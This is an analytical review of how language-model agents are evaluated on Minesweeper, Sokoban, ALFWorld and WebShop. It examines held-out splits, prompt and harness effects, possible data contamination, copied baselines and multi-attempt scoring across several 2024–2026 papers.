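Two simpler tests help explain GPT-3.5's failures. In one, the model had to name the content of the cell at a given position on a 9×9 board. In the other, it had to count how many of a cell's neighbours showed a certain symbol. Li and colleagues presented the board either as a table or as a list of each cell's coordinates and content.

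| Test | Model | Table | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a cell's content | GPT-3.5-16k | 66.7% | 82.3% |
| Name a cell's content | GPT-3.5-instruct | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Count neighbours | GPT-3.5-16k | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| Count neighbours | GPT-3.5-instruct | 16.7% | 30.3% |

When the board is listed by coordinates, naming a cell's content only requires finding the right entry, yet even the better model got nearly one in five wrong. A worked example raised its accuracy to 89.7%. Every deduction in Minesweeper depends on counting neighbours, which the better model did correctly only about a third of the time. Li and colleagues therefore seem too generous in judging that the models read the board well enough not to be severely held back in the game.

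Coordinates also helped GPT-4 play the game. It flagged 45% of the mines with coordinates and 30% with the table. In samples of its reasoning, the researchers judged 26% of the steps accurate and coherent with coordinates and 12% with the table. They found no such steps from GPT-3.5. When they removed one worked example from the prompt, GPT-4's coherent reasoning with coordinates fell by 90%, so it seems to have relied heavily on imitating that example.

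### What models of 2025 and 2026 achieve

Most recent agent papers use the 6×6 board with 3 mines and drop the flags. One of them, *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), trains an agent to find the move that lost a game and try again from there. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts 6 mines on a board of the same size, but gives the agent an opening at the start. The table shows success on the first attempt.

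| Paper | Agent | Mines | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, untrained | 3 | 4.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained with GiGPO | 3 | 52.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 3 | 6.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, trained with RetroAgent | 3 | 48.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o, untrained on the game | 3 | 22.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained on the game | 3 | 24.2% |
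| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained with their method | 3 | 48.4% |
| Arora and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained with their method | 6 | 77.4% |

Training raises small models from about 5% to about 50%, roughly twice the score of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models tested without this training. Both are old by now, however. Judging by the GridProbe results on Sokoban, current models would probably do much better on this board.

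The test set-up can matter as much as the training method. Jiang and colleagues report 52.0% for GiGPO with Qwen3-4B, while Guo and colleagues report 42.2% for the same algorithm, model and type of board. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues allow only seven turns. If the agent opens one cell per turn, it cannot finish the first board shown above, which takes ten clicks even with perfect play. Their agent solved 78.1% of boards within three attempts, so the limit probably rules out no more than about a fifth of them. (Replaying a board after a loss also tells the agent where a mine is, which makes such scores a different measure.)

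Surprisingly, the board with twice as many mines, listed last in the table, has the highest success rate. The opening removes the riskiest part of the game, and Arora and colleagues chose test boards that an agent should be able to finish within 12 turns. The number of mines therefore shows which of two tests is harder only if the other conditions are the same. Within a single set-up, more mines do make the game harder, and the agents that Jiang and colleagues trained did worse on boards with more mines than they had trained on.

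Arora and colleagues also distinguish between agents that hit a mine and agents that survive until the turn limit without opening every safe cell. A success rate counts both as failures. Their method gives partial credit for surviving, in this case half the reward for a win.

| Training | Won | Hit a mine | Survived without finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for winning only | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
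| Half reward for surviving | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |

The second agent's rate of hitting a mine was 11 percentage points lower and its win rate was 10 points higher, while the share of unfinished games barely changed. Most of the first agent's extra losses therefore came from avoidable mistakes rather than bad luck. Even on this denser board, forced guesses can explain only a small part of the first agent's losses.

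The first agent hit mines much more often in the second half of the game. Arora and colleagues attribute this to its reward, which gave nothing for safe moves that did not lead to a win, so a gamble was always worth taking when a win was becoming unlikely. Forced guesses may also be more common late in the game, when the player has already opened the cells that were easy to prove safe. But the second agent kept its error rate low through the last turn, which suggests that the reward was the main cause.

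Partial credit can also go wrong. When the researchers used the same half reward with RLOO, a more standard training algorithm, the agent learned to avoid every mine, but its success rate was 0%.

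## Seen and unseen tests: what is held out, and from whom

A trained agent that wins games it has practised may have memorized them, so researchers keep some games out of training and test the agent on those. These held-out games can differ from the training games a little or a lot. The table starts with the most similar.

| Test | What stays the same | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen split | The rooms, the types of task, and which object has to go where | The positions and numbers of objects |
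| WebShop, test instructions | The shop, its products and its search engine | The instruction |
| ALFWorld, unseen split | The types of task and the commands | The rooms |
| Held-out task type | The commands and the kinds of room and object | What the agent has to do with the object |
| Harder puzzles | The rules | The number of boxes or mines |

WebShop's test is one of the closest to training. Yao and colleagues drew the 500 test instructions at random from the same pool as the training instructions, so the agent gets new requests in the same shop it trained in. The 1,000-product version has about seven goals per product, so if its test goals are a random selection, nearly every product the agent has to find in the test was also the right answer to some training goal.

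### ALFWorld's two test sets

Shridhar and colleagues define a seen test game as one whose task type, object, destination and room occur together in training. Only details such as the objects' location, number and colour differ. In their example, training has three red pencils in a drawer, and the test has two blue pencils on a shelf. The unseen split uses rooms that never occur in training, with different furniture and layouts, although the same pairing of object and destination may have appeared in training.

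Less of this novelty appears in the text game, where a pencil is listed as "pencil 1" with no colour given. To the agent, a new room is mostly a new list of places, perhaps with six drawers instead of four, and the opening observation names them all. A robot must also handle new shapes and textures. In the simulator, an agent using image features succeeded in 11.4% of tasks in seen rooms and 4.5% in unseen ones, a much steeper relative drop than any in the text game's overall results.

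The next table gives the number of games of each type and the text-game results of the 2020 agent, BUTLER. Each row shows the results of a separate copy of BUTLER trained on that type, except the last row, which shows those of a copy trained on all six types.

| Task type | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games | Success, seen | Success, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 790 | 35 | 24 | 61% | 46% |
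| Examine in light | 308 | 13 | 18 | 39% | 22% |
| Clean and place | 650 | 27 | 31 | 44% | 39% |
| Heat and place | 459 | 16 | 23 | 81% | 74% |
| Cool and place | 533 | 25 | 21 | 60% | 100% |
| Pick two and place | 813 | 24 | 17 | 29% | 24% |
| All six | 3,553 | 140 | 134 | 40% | 37% |

Five of the six task types were harder in unseen rooms, but cooling tasks were far easier. Weighted by the number of games, the six specialized agents solved about 52% of both the seen and unseen splits, so the gain in cooling offset the losses elsewhere.

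The pattern also depends on the training run. The table above uses the runs with the best training scores. Elsewhere in the paper, Shridhar and colleagues pick the best of eight runs separately for each split. In those results, cleaning and two-object tasks also have higher success rates in unseen rooms than in seen ones (74% against 67%, and 65% against 54%).

### Is a new room harder?

Shridhar and colleagues intended the unseen split as the test of generalization beyond the training data, but later results often do not show it to be harder than the seen split. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both splits for seven methods on three open models. Four of the methods train the model on the task: ETO, which learns from pairs of failed and successful attempts; WKM, which adds a trained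 model of task knowledge; GLIDER, which divides tasks into subtasks; and the paper's own STEP-HRL, which also uses subtasks but replaces the growing history with a short summary. Across these four methods and three models, the unseen score is higher than the seen score in seven of the 12 comparisons and less than three points lower in the other five.

Models that work from a prompt alone provide a useful check because the experiment gives them no practice in either set of rooms, so neither set should be more familiar. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models and found a large drop in one, a gain in another and no difference in the third.

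| Agent | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned (Micheli and Fleuret) | 91% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, ETO (Zhen and colleagues) | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GLIDER (Zhen and colleagues) | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, WKM (Zhen and colleagues) | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, STEP-HRL (Zhen and colleagues) | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only (Liao and colleagues) | 60.3% | 46.3% |
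| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only (Liao and colleagues) | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only (Liao and colleagues) | 79.7% | 79.7% |

The mix of tasks explains some of the differences between seen and unseen scores. Simple pick-and-place games make up 25% of the seen split but only 18% of the unseen split. This lowers the unseen scores of weak agents, which may be able to do little else. For example, Gemma-4-26B with a ReAct prompt solved 20.1% of the unseen games, and nearly all the games it solved were pick-and-place. With the same success rate on each task type, it would have scored 28% on the seen split, even if the rooms in both splits were equally hard.

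The unseen split, drawn from the part of ALFRED that tests new rooms during development, also covers only four rooms: a kitchen, a bedroom, a bathroom and a living room. All the heating and cooling games therefore take place in the same kitchen. If the objects there mostly lie in the open, any agent will find them quickly. This may help explain the perfect cooling score in 2020 and why a scripted player from 2026 (a fixed program without a language model) needs fewer steps on the unseen split. With so few rooms, a high unseen score is weak evidence that an agent would do well in new homes.

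An agent can also do worse in new rooms because it relies on details of the old ones. MemCo, a system built by Liao and colleagues, lets a model consult notes from earlier games. Local notes contain details of one environment, such as where an object was, while global notes contain general procedures, such as cleaning an object before putting it away. Qwen3-32B solved 89.6% of the unseen games with local notes alone and 97.1% with global notes alone. In seen rooms, adding local notes to the global ones raised success from 96.1% to 97.4%. Training could store the same kind of detail in a model's weights, where it would be harder to detect.

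### A drop in October 2026

One trained agent does show a noticeable drop in unseen rooms. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GiGPO and tested it on 128 episodes from each split. Its success rate fell from 89.1% in seen rooms to 82.8% in unseen ones. Their own agent loses a little reward whenever an observation repeats one from earlier in the episode, and its success rate fell only from 95.3% to 94.5%.

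The GiGPO agent failed 14 episodes in seen rooms and 22 in unseen rooms. The recorded steps show that it never found the object in 11 of the seen-room failures and 15 of the unseen-room failures. In the other 3 and 7, it found the object but still failed. It also returned more often to places it had already visited when the rooms were unseen. The new rooms seem to have made both searching and finishing the task slightly harder. But even this agent did better in unseen rooms on two types of task, cooling an object and examining an object under a lamp.

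Dupty and colleagues conclude that their agent generalizes markedly better, but a second experiment makes this less convincing. They trained two agents for 100 steps with the same settings, except that only one had the penalty for repeated observations.

| Agent after 100 steps | Seen | Unseen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 39.1% | 34.4% | 4.7 points |
| With the penalty | 57.8% | 52.3% | 5.5 points |

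The penalty greatly improved the agent in both splits but did not reduce the drop between them, so it seems to give no special advantage in new rooms. The GiGPO agent's drop could also be partly chance. It is eight episodes, and the 128 unseen episodes contain only 74 different games, so a few hard games that came up more than once could account for much of it.

### New types of task

ALFWorld's seen and unseen splits both use the same six task types as the training games. Jiang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B on four of these types and held out the other two, cooling and two-object tasks, for testing. The table compares the untrained model with versions trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and by LaMer, the group's multi-attempt method.

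| Task type | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine in light | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean and place | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat and place | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool and place (held out) | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Pick two and place (held out) | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did carry over to the held-out types, adding about 15 points on each. But cooling is almost the same job as heating, with a fridge in place of a microwave, and the action list in the prompt shows the cooling command whenever it is available. An agent that had learned heating as a general procedure should do about as well at cooling. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 28 points lower on cooling than on heating, while the gap for LaMer was less than nine points. Two-object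 tasks need no new command, but the agent has to keep going after the first delivery, which no training game required.

The paper does not say how many attempts the agent was allowed for these figures. In the paper's main results for the other environments, LaMer has its largest lead when the agent gets three attempts and can read its own notes between them. If the ALFWorld figures also allow several attempts, part of LaMer's lead on cooling could come from correcting a failed first attempt.

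Ferraz and colleagues' fine-tuned model had scored 94.1% on the official test, but they considered that test too close to the training games, so they made a harder split. Their "easy" group contains pick-and-place tasks, examining objects under a lamp, and cleaning, with 1,748 training games and 73 test games. The "hard" group contains heating, cooling and two-object tasks, with 1,805 training games and 61 test games. The test games come from the official unseen split, so the rooms are new in both groups. The researchers fine-tuned four models on successful expert games from the easy group only.

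| Model | Easy, untrained | Easy, fine-tuned | Hard, untrained | Hard, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 8.2% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 1.4% | 61.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6% | 86.3% | 23.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 6.9% | 98.6% | 3.3% | 23.0% |

Two of the models solved all but one of the 73 easy games but failed about two-thirds or more of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-7B gained 51 points on the easy games and none on the hard ones. The official test could not have shown this gap, because all its task types also occur in training.

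These models transferred less well than the ones that Jiang and colleagues trained, but the experiments differ in several ways. Ferraz and colleagues held out heating as well as cooling, so cleaning was the only similar procedure left in training. They also gave their models no list of available actions and trained them by imitation. The results in the table come after ten passes through the training data. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, success on the held-out types often kept rising well beyond that point, so the table may understate what fine-tuning alone can achieve.

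Ferraz and colleagues then put two similar solved games into the prompt during both training and testing. Success on the hard group rose to between 73.8% and 91.8%, depending on the model. In those tests, the solved games came from the hard group itself, so an agent about to cool a mug could first read how an expert had cooled something else. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use examples, but no evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar type of task on its own.

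### More boxes and more mines

In the puzzle games, researchers can make the test harder without changing the rules. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban with two boxes and Minesweeper with three mines, then tested them with more. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and agents trained with LaMer both did worse on the harder puzzles. At the hardest setting, the LaMer agents were still ahead by 10 percentage points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper.

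Extra boxes or mines would probably lower the score of any imperfect player, including one that had practised with the same number, so the drop does not show that the agents had memorized easy boards. Training a second agent on the harder boards and testing both agents there would be a fairer comparison, because the difference in their scores would show how much the first agent lost by practising only on easier boards.

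LaMer's lead is also hard to interpret. On boards like those in training, its rate of success within three attempts is higher than the best ordinary method's by 12 points in Sokoban and 19 in Minesweeper. If the harder tests count attempts in the same way, most of its lead in Minesweeper disappears as the number of mines grows.

Still, harder boards have an advantage as a test, because newly generated boards at the original difficulty may repeat layouts the agent saw in training. Jiang and colleagues trained their Minesweeper agent for 300 epochs with a batch size of 16. If each epoch was one batch of 16 boards, the agent practised on about 4,800 boards, which, if drawn at random, would cover about half of the 7,140 possible layouts. Recognizing a layout would help only after the first click, since every game starts with the same grid of unopened cells. With six mines there are almost two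 million layouts, so repeats would be rare.

### Unseen by whom?

Researchers call a game unseen if they left it out of their own training. But they nearly always start from a language model that another organization trained, and that model's training data may have already included the game, either in web text used for pre-training or in the developer's later fine-tuning.

ALFWorld solutions could easily have entered a model's training data. The games and rules have been public since 2020, along with an expert program that can solve most of the games. Research papers also print solved episodes, including some from the test set. For example, Dupty and colleagues list the commands their agent used to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine in an unseen room. Web text collected later for training could include that solution. WebShop's 500 test instructions have been fixed since 2022. Random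 Sokoban and Minesweeper boards are less likely to appear in training data, although the data could still include a great deal about how to play.

There is little direct evidence that language models have been trained on the benchmark's test tasks. The most specific comes from Ferraz and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 29.9% of ALFWorld's official unseen games without any ALFWorld training from the researchers, while Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a version of the same size adapted to long texts, solved 5.2%. Both scored below 4% on ScienceWorld, a text environment with school science experiments. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-7B's original training included ALFWorld tasks or close variants, but they could not check.

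The gap has other possible explanations. The long-text version had additional training, which may have made it worse at following this prompt. The first model's score also varies with the harness. Feng and colleagues measured only 14.8% for Qwen2.5-7B before training, even though their prompt listed the available actions. A model that had memorized the solutions would presumably solve more than 30% of the games. The first model might instead have learned the format of the commands and the usual order of steps, which would help in any ALFWorld game, including the unseen ones.

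If the suspicion is right, it affects many results, because training on ALFWorld often starts from Qwen2.5 models. Comparisons between two training methods would still be informative as long as both start from the same model, but a claim that an agent has learned to handle unfamiliar tasks would be much weaker.

Researchers also train their agents on different numbers of ALFWorld games, some on all 3,553 and others on as few as 2,620. Shridhar and colleagues found that more training games improved results in both seen and unseen rooms, while agents with too few games did well in training but failed every test game. Two agents tested on the same 134 unseen games can therefore have trained on quite different numbers of games.

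## How prompts, retries and small test sets change the reported score

Feng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, solved 14.8% of ALFWorld games with a plain prompt, 31.2% with a ReAct prompt and 42.7% with Reflexion, a method in which the model writes notes on its failures. The weights were the same each time, so the whole difference comes from the harness.

### What a harness decides

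Comparing two harnesses for the same game shows the choices most clearly. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assembled 122 text games for *TALES*, including 12 from ALFWorld, and gave every model the same short prompt. Almost all their settings differ from those of Feng and colleagues.

| Setting for ALFWorld | Feng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action list in the prompt | Yes | No |
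| Worked examples | None | None |
| Earlier steps the model can see | The last two | All |
| Step limit | 50 | 100 |
| Form of the reply | Reasoning and an action, at most 512 tokens | One short command |
| Randomness in testing (temperature) | 0.4 | 0 where the model allows it |

The short memory probably hurts general-purpose models more than agents trained in this harness. An agent that has searched a dozen cabinets can't look back at what it found in the first ten. A trained agent can learn to search in a fixed order, where cabinet 5 always follows cabinet 4, so it hardly needs a memory. A general-purpose model has had no practice with this restriction.

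A model that reasons at length may reach the 512-token reply limit before it writes an action, leaving the harness with no valid action to pass to the game. Jiang and colleagues allow 1,024 tokens.

Sokoban scores can also come from different versions of the puzzle. Feng and colleagues report 81.0% on 6×6 boards for a three-billion-parameter model that was given pictures of the boards. Jiang and colleagues report 41.6% on 6×6 boards for a four-billion-parameter model that was given text. Both models were trained with GiGPO. Jiang and colleagues used boards with two boxes, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many boxes theirs had.

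### Examples that resemble the task

The ReAct prompt contains two worked examples of the same type as the game the model will play. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed the examples while keeping the games the same. They ran two versions of GPT-3.5 on 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 games, ten of each type.

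| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type (ReAct) | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Two of another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0% | Prompt too long | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Two of the same type, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |

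When the two examples in the prompt came from another type of game, all four models failed nearly every game, possibly because the examples no longer showed the right commands. For pick-and-place games, for instance, the researchers substituted examples of examining an object under a lamp. A lamp game ends when the player switches on the lamp, so its solution doesn't need the "put" command that pick-and-place games require, and the ReAct prompt has no separate list of commands.

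That can't be the whole explanation, though. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct played two-object games after reading examples with one object. The examples contained every command it needed, and it only had to do the same thing twice, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

The effect of synonyms was much less consistent. The researchers changed 36 names in the examples, such as "cabinet" to "cupboard", but not in the games. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, while GPT-3.5 Instruct improved slightly.

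Verma and colleagues also questioned whether ReAct's "thoughts" work as Yao and colleagues proposed. They moved all the thoughts in each example to the beginning, so they no longer alternated with actions. All three GPT models improved, with GPT-3.5 Instruct rising from 44.7% to 61.9%, but Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 50.0%. They then replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. This made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and raised GPT-4 from 23.3% to 36.6%.

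The researchers conclude that the models imitate similar examples and do not reason, and the GPT results fit this well. But with the stock phrase, Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30.0%, or 16 fewer games out of 60, so the content of the thoughts seems to have helped the strongest of the four models.

All four models are now old. In tests by Cui and colleagues, eight of the ten highest-ranked models solved all 12 ALFWorld games without examples. Ferraz and colleagues put solved games into the prompt and found that similar examples still matter a great deal for small models.

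### Information that the game does not give

Cui and colleagues distinguish two kinds of help. Privileged information is what the agent could never obtain inside the game, such as the action list the game engine computes at every step. Domain information is what the agent could discover by playing or typing "help", such as the general form of a command or the rule that meals can only be cooked in the kitchen.

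One experiment measured the effect of adding the kinds of information that other test set-ups put in their prompts. In it, Qwen3-8B played ten cooking games built with TextWorld, the engine that ALFWorld also uses.

| Information added to the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Forms of commands and rules of the game world | 28% |
| Forms of commands | 32% |
| Action list, as in Feng and colleagues' software | 39% |

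The action list more than doubled the score. The smaller differences are less reliable because there were only ten games. It would also be odd if knowing the rules as well as the commands really made the model worse.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with and without the list of valid actions, three times each. The list helped enormously on ALFWorld, but it did not help in the same way on the TextWorld cooking games, and it lowered success on ScienceWorld. Cui and colleagues point out that some valid actions in those last two environments make the task impossible to finish, and the list presents them next to the useful ones. ScienceWorld's list can also become very long, and training with it took about 54 hours instead of 22.

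Dead ends can't fully explain the pattern, because a faster relative of TextWorld also has them and its scores rose sharply with the list. ALFWorld has a special reason to benefit from the list, which makes up for missing feedback: it is the only one of the five game families that gives no useful message when a command fails.

The best argument for giving agents the list of valid moves is that, without it, a test partly measures whether they can guess if a game accepts "put in" or "put on", which is not an interesting household skill. Cui and colleagues advise against training with privileged information, but for prompts in general they mainly ask researchers to document what they add. That seems reasonable. Two training methods can be compared fairly if both use the same list, but it is hard to support a claim that an agent learned the rules of its environment by exploring if the prompt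 contained every valid move.

### Old baselines in new tables

In May 2025, Feng and colleagues reported that GPT-4o solved 48.0% of ALFWorld games and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60.3%, both from a prompt alone. Later papers have reprinted these numbers for a year and a half as baselines, which are results included for comparison. These papers include *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (Yuan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) and *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026).

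| Paper | Date | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | May 2025 | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues | October 2025 | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | June 2026 | Not listed | 60.3% |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | November 2026 | 48.0% | 60.3% |

These results were almost certainly copied rather than measured again. Independent runs would not agree to a tenth of a point, and these match on the separate task types as well as the overall rate. The one exception looks like a copying error. Yuan and colleagues give Gemini's success rate on cooling tasks as 25.4%, where the original has 26.6%, but their overall rate is the same.

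The numbers therefore describe two models from 2024 and 2025 in one harness, with a memory of two steps, and are a poor guide to what a general-purpose model can do in late 2026. Most of the leading models that Cui and colleagues tested solved all twelve ALFWorld games in their set without the action list. Twelve games are too few to prove that these models would solve nearly all of the standard 134, but enough to show that 60% is out of date.

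Researchers also copy results for training methods. For PPO, RLOO, GRPO and GiGPO on the seven-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues report the same ALFWorld averages and spreads as Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues trained for 150 rounds, while Wang and colleagues trained their agent for 100. The 19.3-point gain over GRPO that Wang and colleagues report therefore comes from comparing training runs by two teams, although the teams used closely matching settings.

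Retraining competing methods instead of copying their published scores can change which method ranks first. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Liu (2026) copied some results for context, but they retrained their main competitors under their own conditions and drew conclusions only from those runs. One competitor was HGPO, which compares actions taken after similar histories. Yuan and colleagues list HGPO at 92.1% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Fan and Liu's runs with the same model, their own method reached 90.1%, which is below that published figure but above the best competitor's 87.8%.

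### Strong models with low scores

Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, succeeded in 17.2% of WebShop episodes. They take this as a sign that even frontier models perform poorly on the benchmark, but the task score suggests another explanation.

Since a successful purchase earns 100 points, the success rate p and the task score S, both out of 100, determine the average score in failed episodes:

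average score in failed episodes = (S − p) ÷ (1 − p/100)

For Qwen3.5-397B this is (27.6 − 17.2) ÷ 0.828, or about 13 points. The table gives the same calculation for other agents, including the 2022 rule that pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result.

| Agent | Task score | Success rate | Average score in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline, full-size shop | 45.6 | 9.6% | 40 |
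| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 23.7% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 35.9% | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.6 | 18.0% | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.6 | 17.2% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GiGPO | 86.2 | 75.2% | 44 |

When the simple rule fails, it still scores 40 points on average because it always buys something, and the product is often roughly right. The four large models score between 10 and 17 points when they fail. Many of their failed episodes probably ended without a purchase, which scores zero, since the models are unlikely to choose much worse products than a rule that never reads a product page. An agent that shops carefully can easily use up the 15 steps these models were allowed, while a trained agent has learned to buy in time. If many episodes did end this way, the 17.2% mostly reflects how the model handled the limit and the format, and adding one sentence about the number of steps to the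 prompt might change it a good deal.

Qwen3.5-397B shows a similar oddity on ALFWorld, where it solved 71.9% of games overall and 70.4% of both the cleaning and the cooling games, but none of the heating games. The percentages are consistent with a test of 128 games, 13 of them heating games. If the model could heat things as reliably as it cools them, the chance of failing all 13 would be less than one in a million. Heating and cooling require the same steps with a different appliance, so a general weakness in planning can't explain the result. The model may, for example, have put the food inside the microwave, as a person would, when the game requires a "heat" command while the player is still holding the food.

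Cui and colleagues found an even clearer case in the recorded games. Models were expected to reply with one command, but Claude Opus 4.8 often kept writing, inventing the game's response and its own next moves, and then treated the invented events as real. In an audit of its runs on human-written adventure games, it did this in 478 of 1,100 replies. Its average best score was 5.3% in this format and 38.9% when it submitted each command through a tool, a fixed form with one field for the command. The tool made almost no difference for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

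### Three attempts at the same game

Retries also raise a score. Jiang and colleagues give an agent up to three attempts at each task, all from the same starting position, and stop when one succeeds. Between attempts, the model reads a record of what it did, with a message that it did not complete the task, and writes a note with a new plan. In their method, LaMer, the next prompt includes both the record and the note.

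LaMer also trains the model on the whole series. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt earns nothing. In LaMer, it earns a share of any later success:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = g⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ 0.6^(m−n) g⁽ᵐ⁾, with the sum running over the later attempts m

Here g⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward from attempt n alone, and the formula leaves out a further discount within each attempt. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds with a reward of 10, the first attempt gets 6 points. If only the third succeeds, with the same reward, the first gets 3.6. A first attempt that fails but reveals something useful is therefore worth repeating.

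The next table gives the main results for Qwen3-4B. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt, then the percentage solved within three attempts.

| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 6.8% → 12.9% | 4.5% → 8.6% | 1.4% → 2.3% |
| Untrained, ReAct | 7.2% → 12.5% | 6.3% → 10.9% | 3.1% → 4.5% |
| Untrained, Reflexion | 6.4% → 12.1% | 5.5% → 9.8% | 2.7% → 3.5% |
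| PPO | 12.5% → 16.8% | 29.7% → 35.5% | 53.1% → 54.9% |
| RLOO | 13.5% → 18.8% | 48.8% → 51.6% | 67.6% → 69.1% |
| GRPO | 22.9% → 27.0% | 36.3% → 40.4% | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| GiGPO | 41.6% → 44.1% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 73.4% → 75.2% |
| LaMer | 42.4% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 74.4% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

The number of attempts changes which method scores best. GiGPO beats LaMer in Minesweeper and WebShop with one attempt, but LaMer leads in every environment with three, including by 19 points in Minesweeper and 14 in WebShop. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures and doesn't mention that they require three attempts.

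LaMer's rise in Minesweeper from 44.1% to 74.4% looks like learning from mistakes, but a rise of this size can also come from luck. Suppose an agent learns nothing between attempts and has a 44.1% chance of winning any board. Its chance of winning at least once in three independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.441)³ = 82.5%

This is higher than what LaMer achieved. Real boards vary in difficulty, so an agent that learns nothing would gain less than this because it would keep losing on the hard ones. We can't tell how much less from the success rates alone.

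GiGPO's agent gained only three points from its extra attempts. After two attempts it had won 54.9% of boards, against 66.4% for LaMer's agent. On the second try it won only 6% of the boards it had lost at first, compared with 40% for LaMer's. This is partly because ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent predictable, and an agent that repeats its moves on the same board will lose in the same way. Jiang and colleagues sampled many games per board and found that GiGPO's agent tended to repeat the same sequence of moves, while LaMer's varied its play more. Some of LaMer's advantage on later attempts could therefore come from this variety rather than from using its notes.

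The main comparison also gave only LaMer access to the earlier attempts. In an additional test, the researchers gave GiGPO's agent the same records and notes.

| Solved within three attempts | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, no memory of earlier attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, with memory | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, with memory | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

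Adding memory notes to the prompt raised the Minesweeper score of GiGPO's agent by about five points and cut LaMer's lead from 19 points to 14. The remaining lead is good evidence that LaMer's training helps over several attempts. But GiGPO's agent had never trained with notes in its prompt, so the test can't show how much of the lead comes from better exploration and how much from familiarity with the format.

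What the memory contains matters about as much as the choice of method. When the researchers trained LaMer with different kinds of memory, they got these results within three attempts:

| Memory between attempts | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of moves only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Written note only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

The notes help in Sokoban and Minesweeper, and they work better without the full record. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short note gives more focused guidance. However, no version lets LaMer's agent play three times with no memory. That test would show how much of the rise comes from variety and how much from using the earlier attempts.

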